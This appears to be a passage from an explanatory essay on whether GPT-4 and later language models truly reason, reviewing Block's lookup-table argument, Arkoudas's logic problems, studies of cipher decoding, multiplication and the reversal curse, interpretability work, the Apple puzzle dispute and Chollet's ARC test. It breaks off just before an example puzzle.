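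GPT-4 is a transformer, a type of neural network that can learn a general procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out from its parameters which algorithm it had learned. They then copied it into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both operations. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had learned anything similar, because training a network only on six-digit sums strongly favors learning to do them well.

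### A machine with every answer in a table

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of verbatim recall in his 1981 article "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as theirs and types the next line from it. For an hour, nobody could tell the machine from an intelligent person by its answers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

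If Block is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its outputs. A system could pass one bar exam by looking up the answers in a table that fits on a few sheets of paper. This supports the weak denial, that exam scores alone can't establish general intelligence.

But nobody could build Block's machine. Even if a conversation were only 100 words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is and requires only that the machine be conceivable. Because real systems have limited memory, correct answers to a wide range of new questions are good evidence that a system uses some method more general than recall, although they don't show how general it is.

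### Arkoudas's 21 problems

Konstantine Arkoudas (2023) made the bluntest case that GPT-4 cannot reason at all. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, he concluded from his own tests that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He wrote that language models build genuine abstractions and can be creative, and he did not think they were stochastic parrots. He thought that only tests of a particular system could settle whether it reasons.

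Arkoudas defines reasoning as making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them. An argument has premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. He focuses on deduction, which aims at valid arguments, because it has clear standards. He also counts calculation and the search for counterexamples as reasoning. By this definition, a correct answer with a bad justification is not reasoning, so a multiple-choice exam cannot test for reasoning.

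He therefore used 21 problems and read GPT-4's explanations closely. He made up most of the problems and altered the others to make them harder to recognise. He often asked GPT-4 to defend or correct what it had written. By his account, it solved none of them.

One problem concerned a woman called Mable, who had a heart rate of 75 at 9 a.m. and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 p.m., and who died at 11 p.m. The question was whether she was alive at noon. A person could answer it knowing only that people do not come back to life. GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say definitely. It noted that she was alive at the time of both measurements but did not conclude that she was alive in between, and it recommended an examination by a healthcare professional. Training to be cautious about medical questions may have contributed to this answer.

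In another problem, Arkoudas asked for a case in which everything with property P also has property Q, but some object a has P and lacks Q. No such case exists. If all dogs are animals, for example, Rex can't be a dog without being an animal. GPT-4 offered a case in which P meant "even", Q meant "positive" and a was 2, and claimed that 2 is not positive. When Arkoudas questioned this, it tried other examples and eventually conceded that there might be none. He then asked it to prove whether such a case exists, and it produced a "proof" that one does. This reversal is more damaging than the first mistake, because someone who had understood why the task was impossible would not have tried to prove that it could be done.

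These are serious failures, but 21 problems are too few to support "utterly incapable". If GPT-4 could solve a share p of such problems, its chance of failing all 21 would be

(1 − p)²¹,

which is about 5% when p is 13%. So even if the problems were a random sample, GPT-4 might still have been able to solve one in eight. They were not a random sample, because Arkoudas chose them himself. He also tested only the GPT-4 of mid-2023. He warned that it could give different answers on different runs, though he found that the errors tended to recur. GPT-4's success with analogies in invented alphabets, when it could write code, is hard to square with a complete inability to reason.

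Arkoudas did not give the problems to a human comparison group. One of them was a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people fail in its original form. He argues that untrained people are the wrong comparison, just as one wouldn't judge singing by how people sing in the shower. Trained reasoners make mistakes too, he says, but anyone who made these mistakes repeatedly would lack basic concepts such as logical entailment. That is a fair inference about a person, but Melanie Mitchell's objection to exam scores, that a pass may not mean the same for a machine as for a person, applies to failures too.

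### The influence of likely text

Arkoudas's examples show that GPT-4 failed but not why. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict GPT-4's failures from its training. Because it had mainly learned to predict internet text, they expected it to do better when a task was common in such text and when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, though neither should matter to someone following a procedure.

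One test used a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers the word. The steps are the same for likely and unlikely sentences, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely ones and only 13% of the unlikely ones.

GPT-4 also did much better with some shifts than with others, getting 82% right with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but 2% with a shift of two. Familiarity probably explains the difference, because a shift of one is an obvious choice for an example and a shift of three is the cipher traditionally associated with Julius Caesar. Difficulty can't explain it, since two is between one and three. The table shows some of GPT-4's other results.

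| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put reversed words back in order | Likely sentence: 97% | Unlikely sentence: 53% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Multiply and add | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |

The common calculation in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which are about equally common in text. It scored 82% and 80%, and their account predicts such similar scores.

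GPT-4's mistakes fit the account too. One sentence ended in the strange phrase "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded it as "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues explain such mistakes in terms of probability:

odds of an answer = odds given the coded letters × odds in ordinary text.

Suppose that, given GPT-4's imperfect grasp of the cipher, "owl" fits the letters 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in ordinary text. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "own". A perfect decoder would rule out "own" from the letters alone, so the likelihood of each word in ordinary text would not matter. That likelihood matters more when the model decodes the cipher less reliably. GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift of ten at all, and it sometimes gave famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

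This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply carrying out the steps of the cipher. GPT-4 also decoded some unlikely sentences correctly, which is evidence against pure recall because it could hardly have remembered them. McCoy and colleagues had no human comparison group, and people also tend to read the word they expect. But someone who could decode shifts of one and three would not normally fail at two.

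Reasoning models reduced the problem but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. It scored 99.9% with second letters, compared with GPT-4's 3%. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on alphabetical and reverse order, but the advantage for alphabetical order returned when the researchers made the task harder by using lists in which every word began with i. A model can therefore do equally well on rare and common tasks simply because both are too easy to show a difference. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its results may not hold for newer reasoning models.

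### Remembered pieces of a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different mechanism, in which models solve long problems by matching parts of them to calculations seen in training. The paper draws each problem as a graph in which every intermediate result feeds into later ones. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Multiplying larger numbers takes more steps, and more of those steps depend on earlier results.

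"Faith and Fate", a 2023 paper, reports that GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. To see whether more practice would help, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained on the written steps as well as the answers. A person who has learned long multiplication can also multiply larger numbers, though more slowly and with more mistakes, so GPT-3 had probably not learned the general procedure.

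The researchers also counted how often the parts of each calculation had appeared in the training examples. The parts of problems that the model got right had appeared much more often. Pattern matching would explain this, but the common parts may also be easier, so the correlation can't show that familiarity was the cause. The written steps provide better evidence. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The model evidently reached those answers in some way that did not depend on the steps it had written down.

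Models can get multiplication answers partly right by using shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digits depend mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned these shortcuts. GPT-4 seems to have used them on one of Arkoudas's problems, which asked it to choose two numbers and multiply them. It gave 1,405 × 1,421 as 1,996,025. The correct answer is 1,996,505, so it got the first four digits and the last one right, but not the two in between, where there is no such shortcut. Of the four methods, this looks more like a bundle of rules of thumb than recall or long multiplication.

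### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a gap in how language models store facts. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it did not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. Across 1,000 celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time. When the researchers asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, it was right 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

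Fame could explain part of this, since there is much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother. GPT-4 might also have withheld answers because it was trained to protect people's privacy. The researchers therefore invented facts, such as the name of the composer of a piece called "Abyssal Melodies", and trained GPT-3 on them in one order only. When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it almost never could, and the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

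The way a model is trained may explain why it can state a fact in one direction but not in reverse. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes the model more likely to produce her name after his, but doesn't directly make it more likely to produce his name after hers. A person who learns that A is B can usually also say that B is A, though people also find some things harder to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet.

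GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when the prompt stated it in one order. It had trouble retrieving what it had stored, so the problem is more relevant to the reliability of GPT-4's knowledge than to its logic.

The reversal curse also does not affect all language models equally. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Meta's Llama, was about 80% accurate on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) made models much better at such tasks by training them on text in both normal and reverse order, while keeping names intact.

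### How errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect long problems to defeat language models. If each step is right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then the chance of getting all n steps right is

pⁿ.

At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 100 steps it is about 13%. This would explain how a model could do well on exam questions, which take only a few steps each, and badly on a project that takes hundreds. Small improvements in accuracy make a large difference. The chance of success falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

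The calculation is correct, but real mistakes are rarely independent. If a model always gets certain kinds of problem wrong and the rest right, its mistakes will cluster in a few tasks and most long tasks will succeed. More importantly, someone who notices a mistake can go back and fix it. Dziri and colleagues allow for this in a second version of the argument. Let e be the chance of making a mistake at a step when everything so far is right, and c the chance of getting back on track when something is wrong. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

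sₙ = (1 − e) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁).

After many steps, the chance of success settles at c / (c + e). The researchers assume that c is very small because a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer only by luck. With e = 0.02 and c = 0.001, the long-run chance of success is about 5%. But if the model checks its work and fixes one in five outstanding mistakes at each step, c is 0.2 and the chance of success stays at about 91%, however long the task is. The formula can therefore support pessimism or optimism, depending on how well the model corrects itself.

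GPT-4 did not correct itself well. In Arkoudas's transcripts, it often apologised for a mistake and then made another. A model that misses an error the first time may miss it again for the same reason. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found that self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, brought only limited gains. Agent workflows, which organise the model's work into a planned series of subtasks, helped significantly on every kind of task, but o1 did even better on most tasks.

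Tools can reduce mistakes as well as help to find them. If a calculator reliably does 40 of the 50 steps, the model has to do only ten itself, and at 98% accuracy per step it gets all ten right 82% of the time. Running a program also reveals many errors that its author would have missed. Arkoudas objects that tools do not solve the problem of reasoning, because deciding how to divide a task and which tool to use is itself reasoning. Some reasoning does remain, but deciding to use a calculator for a multiplication is much easier than doing it in one's head, and GPT-4 had chosen suitable programs for the letter-string puzzles without help. Neither tools nor checking will help after a mistake that can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person.

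Newer models have made the pessimistic version hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which presumably need long chains of reasoning. Either it makes mistakes extremely rarely at each step, or it corrects a good share of them.

### Looking inside the models

If Block is right that intelligence depends on how a system gets its answers, the best evidence would come from inside the network. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind simple arithmetic in four openly available models, including two versions of Llama 3. Their method works roughly as follows:

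1. Give the model a sum it can do, such as 226 − 68, and record the activity of its parts.
2. Do the same with another sum, such as 21 + 17.
3. Run the first sum again, but replace the activity of one part with its activity from the second sum.
4. If this makes the correct answer much less likely, that part matters for the calculation.

In the smaller Llama model, the parts the researchers found this way accounted for 96% of its performance on such sums. Within them, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, did most of the computation in the layers that produce the answer. Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One became active when a subtraction's result was between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as answers. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind.

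Such rules can add up to an exact answer. Suppose one rule gives a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets three points. Nikankin and colleagues call the models' actual mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that these models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Their study covers short sums that the models answered without writing out any steps, and it did not include GPT-4.

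Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found something closer to step-by-step inference in one of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have produced the answer by associating Dallas and capitals with Austin, or by identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieving the capital of Texas.

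The researchers built a simplified copy of the network whose parts were easier to interpret, and found one group of parts that represented Texas and another that represented the task of naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group in the original model and activated the corresponding group for California, the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain that. But they also found that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route when answering the same question.

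The same study found signs of planning. When the model was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it activated "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the second line. Changing the planned word affected how the line ended. A system that produces one word at a time can still prepare for later words. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

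These results are persuasive as examples because the interventions changed the model's answers as the explanation predicted, but they are poor evidence of how often models reason this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that they selected successful cases, and that even these reveal a small fraction of what the model was doing.

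### Why "pattern matching or reasoning" may be a false choice

People also combine memory with procedures. A child who multiplies 7 by 49 on paper recalls that 7 × 9 is 63 instead of working it out, and follows a procedure to know which products to recall and where to write them. Having memorised single steps therefore does not count against a language model. Dziri and colleagues found a weakness in how models combine the steps.

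Rules of thumb don't fit neatly under either pattern matching or reasoning. With enough of them, a model can give exact answers to sums it has never seen, which it couldn't do by matching to stored examples. But calling this reasoning suggests that the model can handle any case, and it may fail on longer numbers, where a general procedure would still work.

The same model may also use different methods for different questions, or several at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the Dallas question. One might expect this, since training rewards accurate prediction by any method. A model can complete a famous quotation from memory, but there are too many possible sums to memorize, so predicting them well requires a more general method.

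The argument about replacing people depends more on how far a model's methods extend beyond familiar cases than on whether those methods count as reasoning. An employer might accept a bundle of rules for handling routine invoices but not for detecting a new kind of fraud. Outside researchers had to judge the reach of GPT-4's methods from its answers because OpenAI kept its parameters private, so they could not examine its internals as Nikankin and colleagues did with Llama.

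## What a failed test proves

Much of the evidence against GPT-4 having human-level intelligence consists of wrong answers. Sceptics of the exam scores pointed out that a right answer may come from memory. Wrong answers need the same scrutiny, because a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". If the same person can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, they lack the knowledge to do so.

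Psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to compare different minds, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should do the same with machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows, which they only had to watch. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall.

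Removing an obstacle can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak English, but their vocal tracts may be the problem. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack human language than their failure to speak was.

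The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard. They complain that researchers readily question a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value.

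### Obstacles that can hide an ability

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

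The form of a question can matter too. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The models often scored higher by the second method, so a model can follow a rule of grammar and still do badly when asked about it.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe failures that come from too little computation. An experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few internal steps it preferred "jars", but after more steps it preferred "glow sticks". They also describe a small network that had learned a general method for a type of addition, but memorised answers interfered with the method until further training removed them.

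The way a model receives text can also cause failures. A word such as "strawberry" may reach it as two or three tokens rather than as individual letters, so miscounting the r's is weak evidence about whether it can count objects. Webb and colleagues similarly attributed GPT-4's trouble with reordered alphabets to difficulty with counting.

Explanations like these need testing, because conditions are never ideal and one could blame any failure on some obstacle. A good explanation predicts that the model will succeed once the obstacle is gone, as Lampinen's did. Any help in removing the obstacle must not solve the problem for the model, and people should get similar help. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a worked example revealed an ability or taught it.

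Millière and Rathkopf warn against a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. On their view, a model can add if its method is general, even if unusual, but not if it looks up memorised sums. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which is judging machines against an inflated picture of what people can do.

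### Apple's four puzzles

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The researchers worked at Apple, and some had also written *GSM-Symbolic*, the study of altered school arithmetic problems.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to near zero |
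|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs in a two-seat boat | Mostly from 3 pairs |
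| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in proportion to n | By 30 blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, but not GPT-4. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. Claude and R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both failed almost completely. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models' chains of thought became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also put a step-by-step method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had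 not developed "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, take about 41,000 tokens. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, so a model that fails with 13 disks may only have run out of tokens. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

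The length limit would explain unfinished lists, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. On the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

Another objection was that small slips add up over a long solution, as in Dziri and colleagues' calculation. The reported results allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, and the chance of a slip on each move stays the same, its success rate with eight disks should be

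0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66%.

In fact it was close to zero. Claude must therefore have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle, so a constant error rate can't explain the collapse.

Lawsen was right about a serious error in River Crossing. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study counted these cases as failures by the models. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed them, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that their main findings still held, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

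Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. This is fair, since sceptics of the exam scores also worry that models are recalling material from training. But the programs do suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle and struggled to carry out the solution, which would also explain why giving them a method in the prompt did not help.

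### What the reruns found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the current position. This kept every answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without ever finishing.

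The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with a four-seat boat, even with 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with two and three pairs in a two-seat boat, although most of the models in the Apple study had failed with three pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs in a three-seat boat.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple routine solves the puzzle. One pair can stay with the boat and take one other pair across on each trip. This never separates an actor from their own agent, and it takes only 99 trips over and 98 back. The three-seat puzzles are much shorter but have no such routine, so a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Still, a model that makes nearly 200 correct crossings can carry out at least some long procedures.

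The Hanoi failure therefore supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred moves of a puzzle they knew how to solve, even when they had enough room. The River Crossing results aren't evidence of a general limit. These findings don't show that the models couldn't reason, and neither study tested people. Someone with a wooden set could probably solve the eight-disk puzzle slowly, but writing out all 255 moves without one might be much harder.

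Researchers still use Tower of Hanoi to study long procedures. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and requires them to write down the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

### Mistakes that people make too

People also fail logic tests in predictable ways. If all students read and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because all the essay writers might be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway, but far fewer accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors", which makes the conclusion harder to believe without changing the logic.

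Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems of this kind to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Both the people and the models tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task, which Arkoudas had adapted for GPT-4. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, because they can see why they should check what a 16-year-old is drinking.

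In this experiment everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one-in-six chance of being right. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they also tended to do better with realistic rules. An earlier study found that even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary versions, so training does not remove the difficulty for people.

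A model's sensitivity to content is weak evidence that it can't reason, because most people don't reason equally well about every subject either. For example, GPT-4 did worse on logical deductions when the premises contradicted common sense, but the same might well have been true of people.

Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is plausible is a more serious error when the claim is that a model can do a job. A lawyer has to catch this error, so for legal work the model should be compared with trained lawyers. A reviewer who shares the model's bias may also miss its mistakes.

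It also matters whether the error goes away with help. On a simpler test, where people and models did well, a few examples almost eliminated the influence of a problem's content on the answers of Chinchilla, one of Google DeepMind's models, but examples did not remove it on the harder tasks. An error that persists despite clear instructions, examples and time to work is stronger evidence of a real weakness, even if people make it too.

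A human-like error doesn't show that a model reasons like a person, either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's mistakes from text, or that both people and models may expect believable conclusions because doing so helps in ordinary situations. People and models also tended to make different errors in the card task. People more often picked the two cards named in the rule, while models more often picked a card like F, to which the rule does not apply.

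### From one model to all of them

The claim that GPT-4 fails at a task can remain true even if later models succeed. The claim that no language model can do the task also covers future models, so a single success refutes it. Several claims from 2022 and 2023 sounded like the broader one, though they were not always meant that way.

In 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published "Large language models still can't plan", a title whose "still" suggests a claim about the models of the time. According to Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, OpenAI's o1 later did significantly better on such puzzles than earlier models. In their own tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% of Blocks World puzzles with four blocks. The title is therefore false as a claim about all language models, unless reasoning models don't count as language models. However, the Apple results give reason to doubt that the models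 of early 2025 could plan reliably over much longer sequences.

The 2023 paper on the reversal curse is subtitled "LLMs trained on 'A is B' fail to learn 'B is A'". That claim holds up fairly well for models trained in the usual way, but not for language models in general, since GLM and models trained on reversed text did much better.

*Faith and Fate: Limits of Transformers on Compositionality*, also from 2023, predicted that errors would build up until models failed at long problems. Lawsen objects that this prediction assumes a model cannot recognise and adapt to its own limitations. Given GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics, the prediction looks wrong about long reasoning in general. It may still hold for a model that writes out every step and rarely catches its mistakes, and the Hanoi results fit that narrower claim.

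An older case from image recognition shows that even a fair test can mislead. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than chance. The researchers described this as a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, which pass information in only one direction. Firestone considered common explanations for such failures, such as unequal answer choices, and judged that these networks differ deeply from people. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback, which feedforward networks lack, might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The failure of these nine networks did not establish that every feedforward network would fail.

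### When a failure is good evidence

A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability when:

- the problem has a solution, the scoring is correct and the answer fits within the output limit;
- the model understands the instructions and can read the material;
- it keeps failing over many attempts, with different prompts, a few examples and enough room to work;
- people who have the ability usually succeed with similar help;
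- it also fails on other problems that need the same ability but look different.

To extend the conclusion to all language models, researchers would need to show that models with different training, including the newest, also fail. They would also need a tested explanation of why more training or a different method would not help.

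## Learning unfamiliar tasks

The fourth premise of the argument from exam scores is that GPT-4's ability extends to tasks unlike those in its training data. Altered exam problems are a weak test of this, because each still has the same kind of solution as the original. A stronger test uses problems that nobody has practised and gives the model only a few examples to learn from. The best-known tests of this kind began with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google.

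### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it gains new skills. He argues that developers can raise a program's skill at any known task almost without limit by building in knowledge of the task or supplying endless training data, but that neither makes the program better at learning anything else. On this view, GPT-4's bar exam score measures its skill. Judging its intelligence would also require knowing how much legal text it had trained on and how closely the exam resembled that text.

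In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

The full version also weights each task by how much people value it. Chollet defines the last three terms by reference to the shortest computer program that solves the task:

- Skill is how well the learner ends up doing on new cases of the task.
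- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of that program still missing if one has only the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the practice cases. It is 0 if the test requires nothing beyond what worked in practice.
- Prior knowledge, from 0 to 1, is the share of the program that the learner already has before practice. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
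- Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives during practice, on the same scale. It can exceed 1, because information counts again each time a slow learner needs to hear it repeated.

Suppose Carla and David both learn a new card game to a skill of 0.9, and its generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for each. Carla has never played cards, so her prior knowledge is 0.1, and she needs experience of 0.5. David has played similar games for years, so his prior knowledge is 0.5, and he needs experience of 0.4.

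Carla: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.6
David: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.4

David and Carla play equally well, and David needed less practice, but Carla scores higher because she started with much less. A program with the whole solution built in would score zero however well it played, because it would have nothing left to work out.

No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so the formula can't be used to calculate a score for GPT-4. It is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests. Chollet doesn't claim that it is the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That may be enough for the argument about replacing people, because most jobs include tasks that nobody foresaw when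 hiring.

### The experience people bring

One objection is that people don't start from nothing either. An adult who solves a new puzzle in a minute has spent decades seeing, handling and counting objects and playing games. If all of that experience goes into the formula's denominator, human learning looks much less efficient.

Chollet proposes comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on tasks that require only the knowledge people are born with. He takes his list of this innate knowledge from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to the theory, people innately expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some objects to act on goals, and have a sense of small numbers and basic geometry, such as inside and outside. A test built on this list would leave out language, arrows and anything else people have to learn.

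A test that assumes only core knowledge removes the advantage of knowing law or chess, but an adult has also practised using core knowledge for a lifetime. Chollet concedes that the exact content of innate knowledge is an open problem and that his test may not capture it well. He also says that a system with less of this knowledge is at a disadvantage. That is a serious concern with GPT-4, which learned about objects mostly from text. If it fails, it may be a poor learner, or it may lack background that every child has. The difference might not matter to someone deciding whether to use it for a job, but it does matter to anyone who concludes from the failure that it can't reason.

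### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles that he wrote by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer is correct only if every cell is right. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

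Here is a small invented puzzle of the same type, with a digit for each colour and 0 for black:

```
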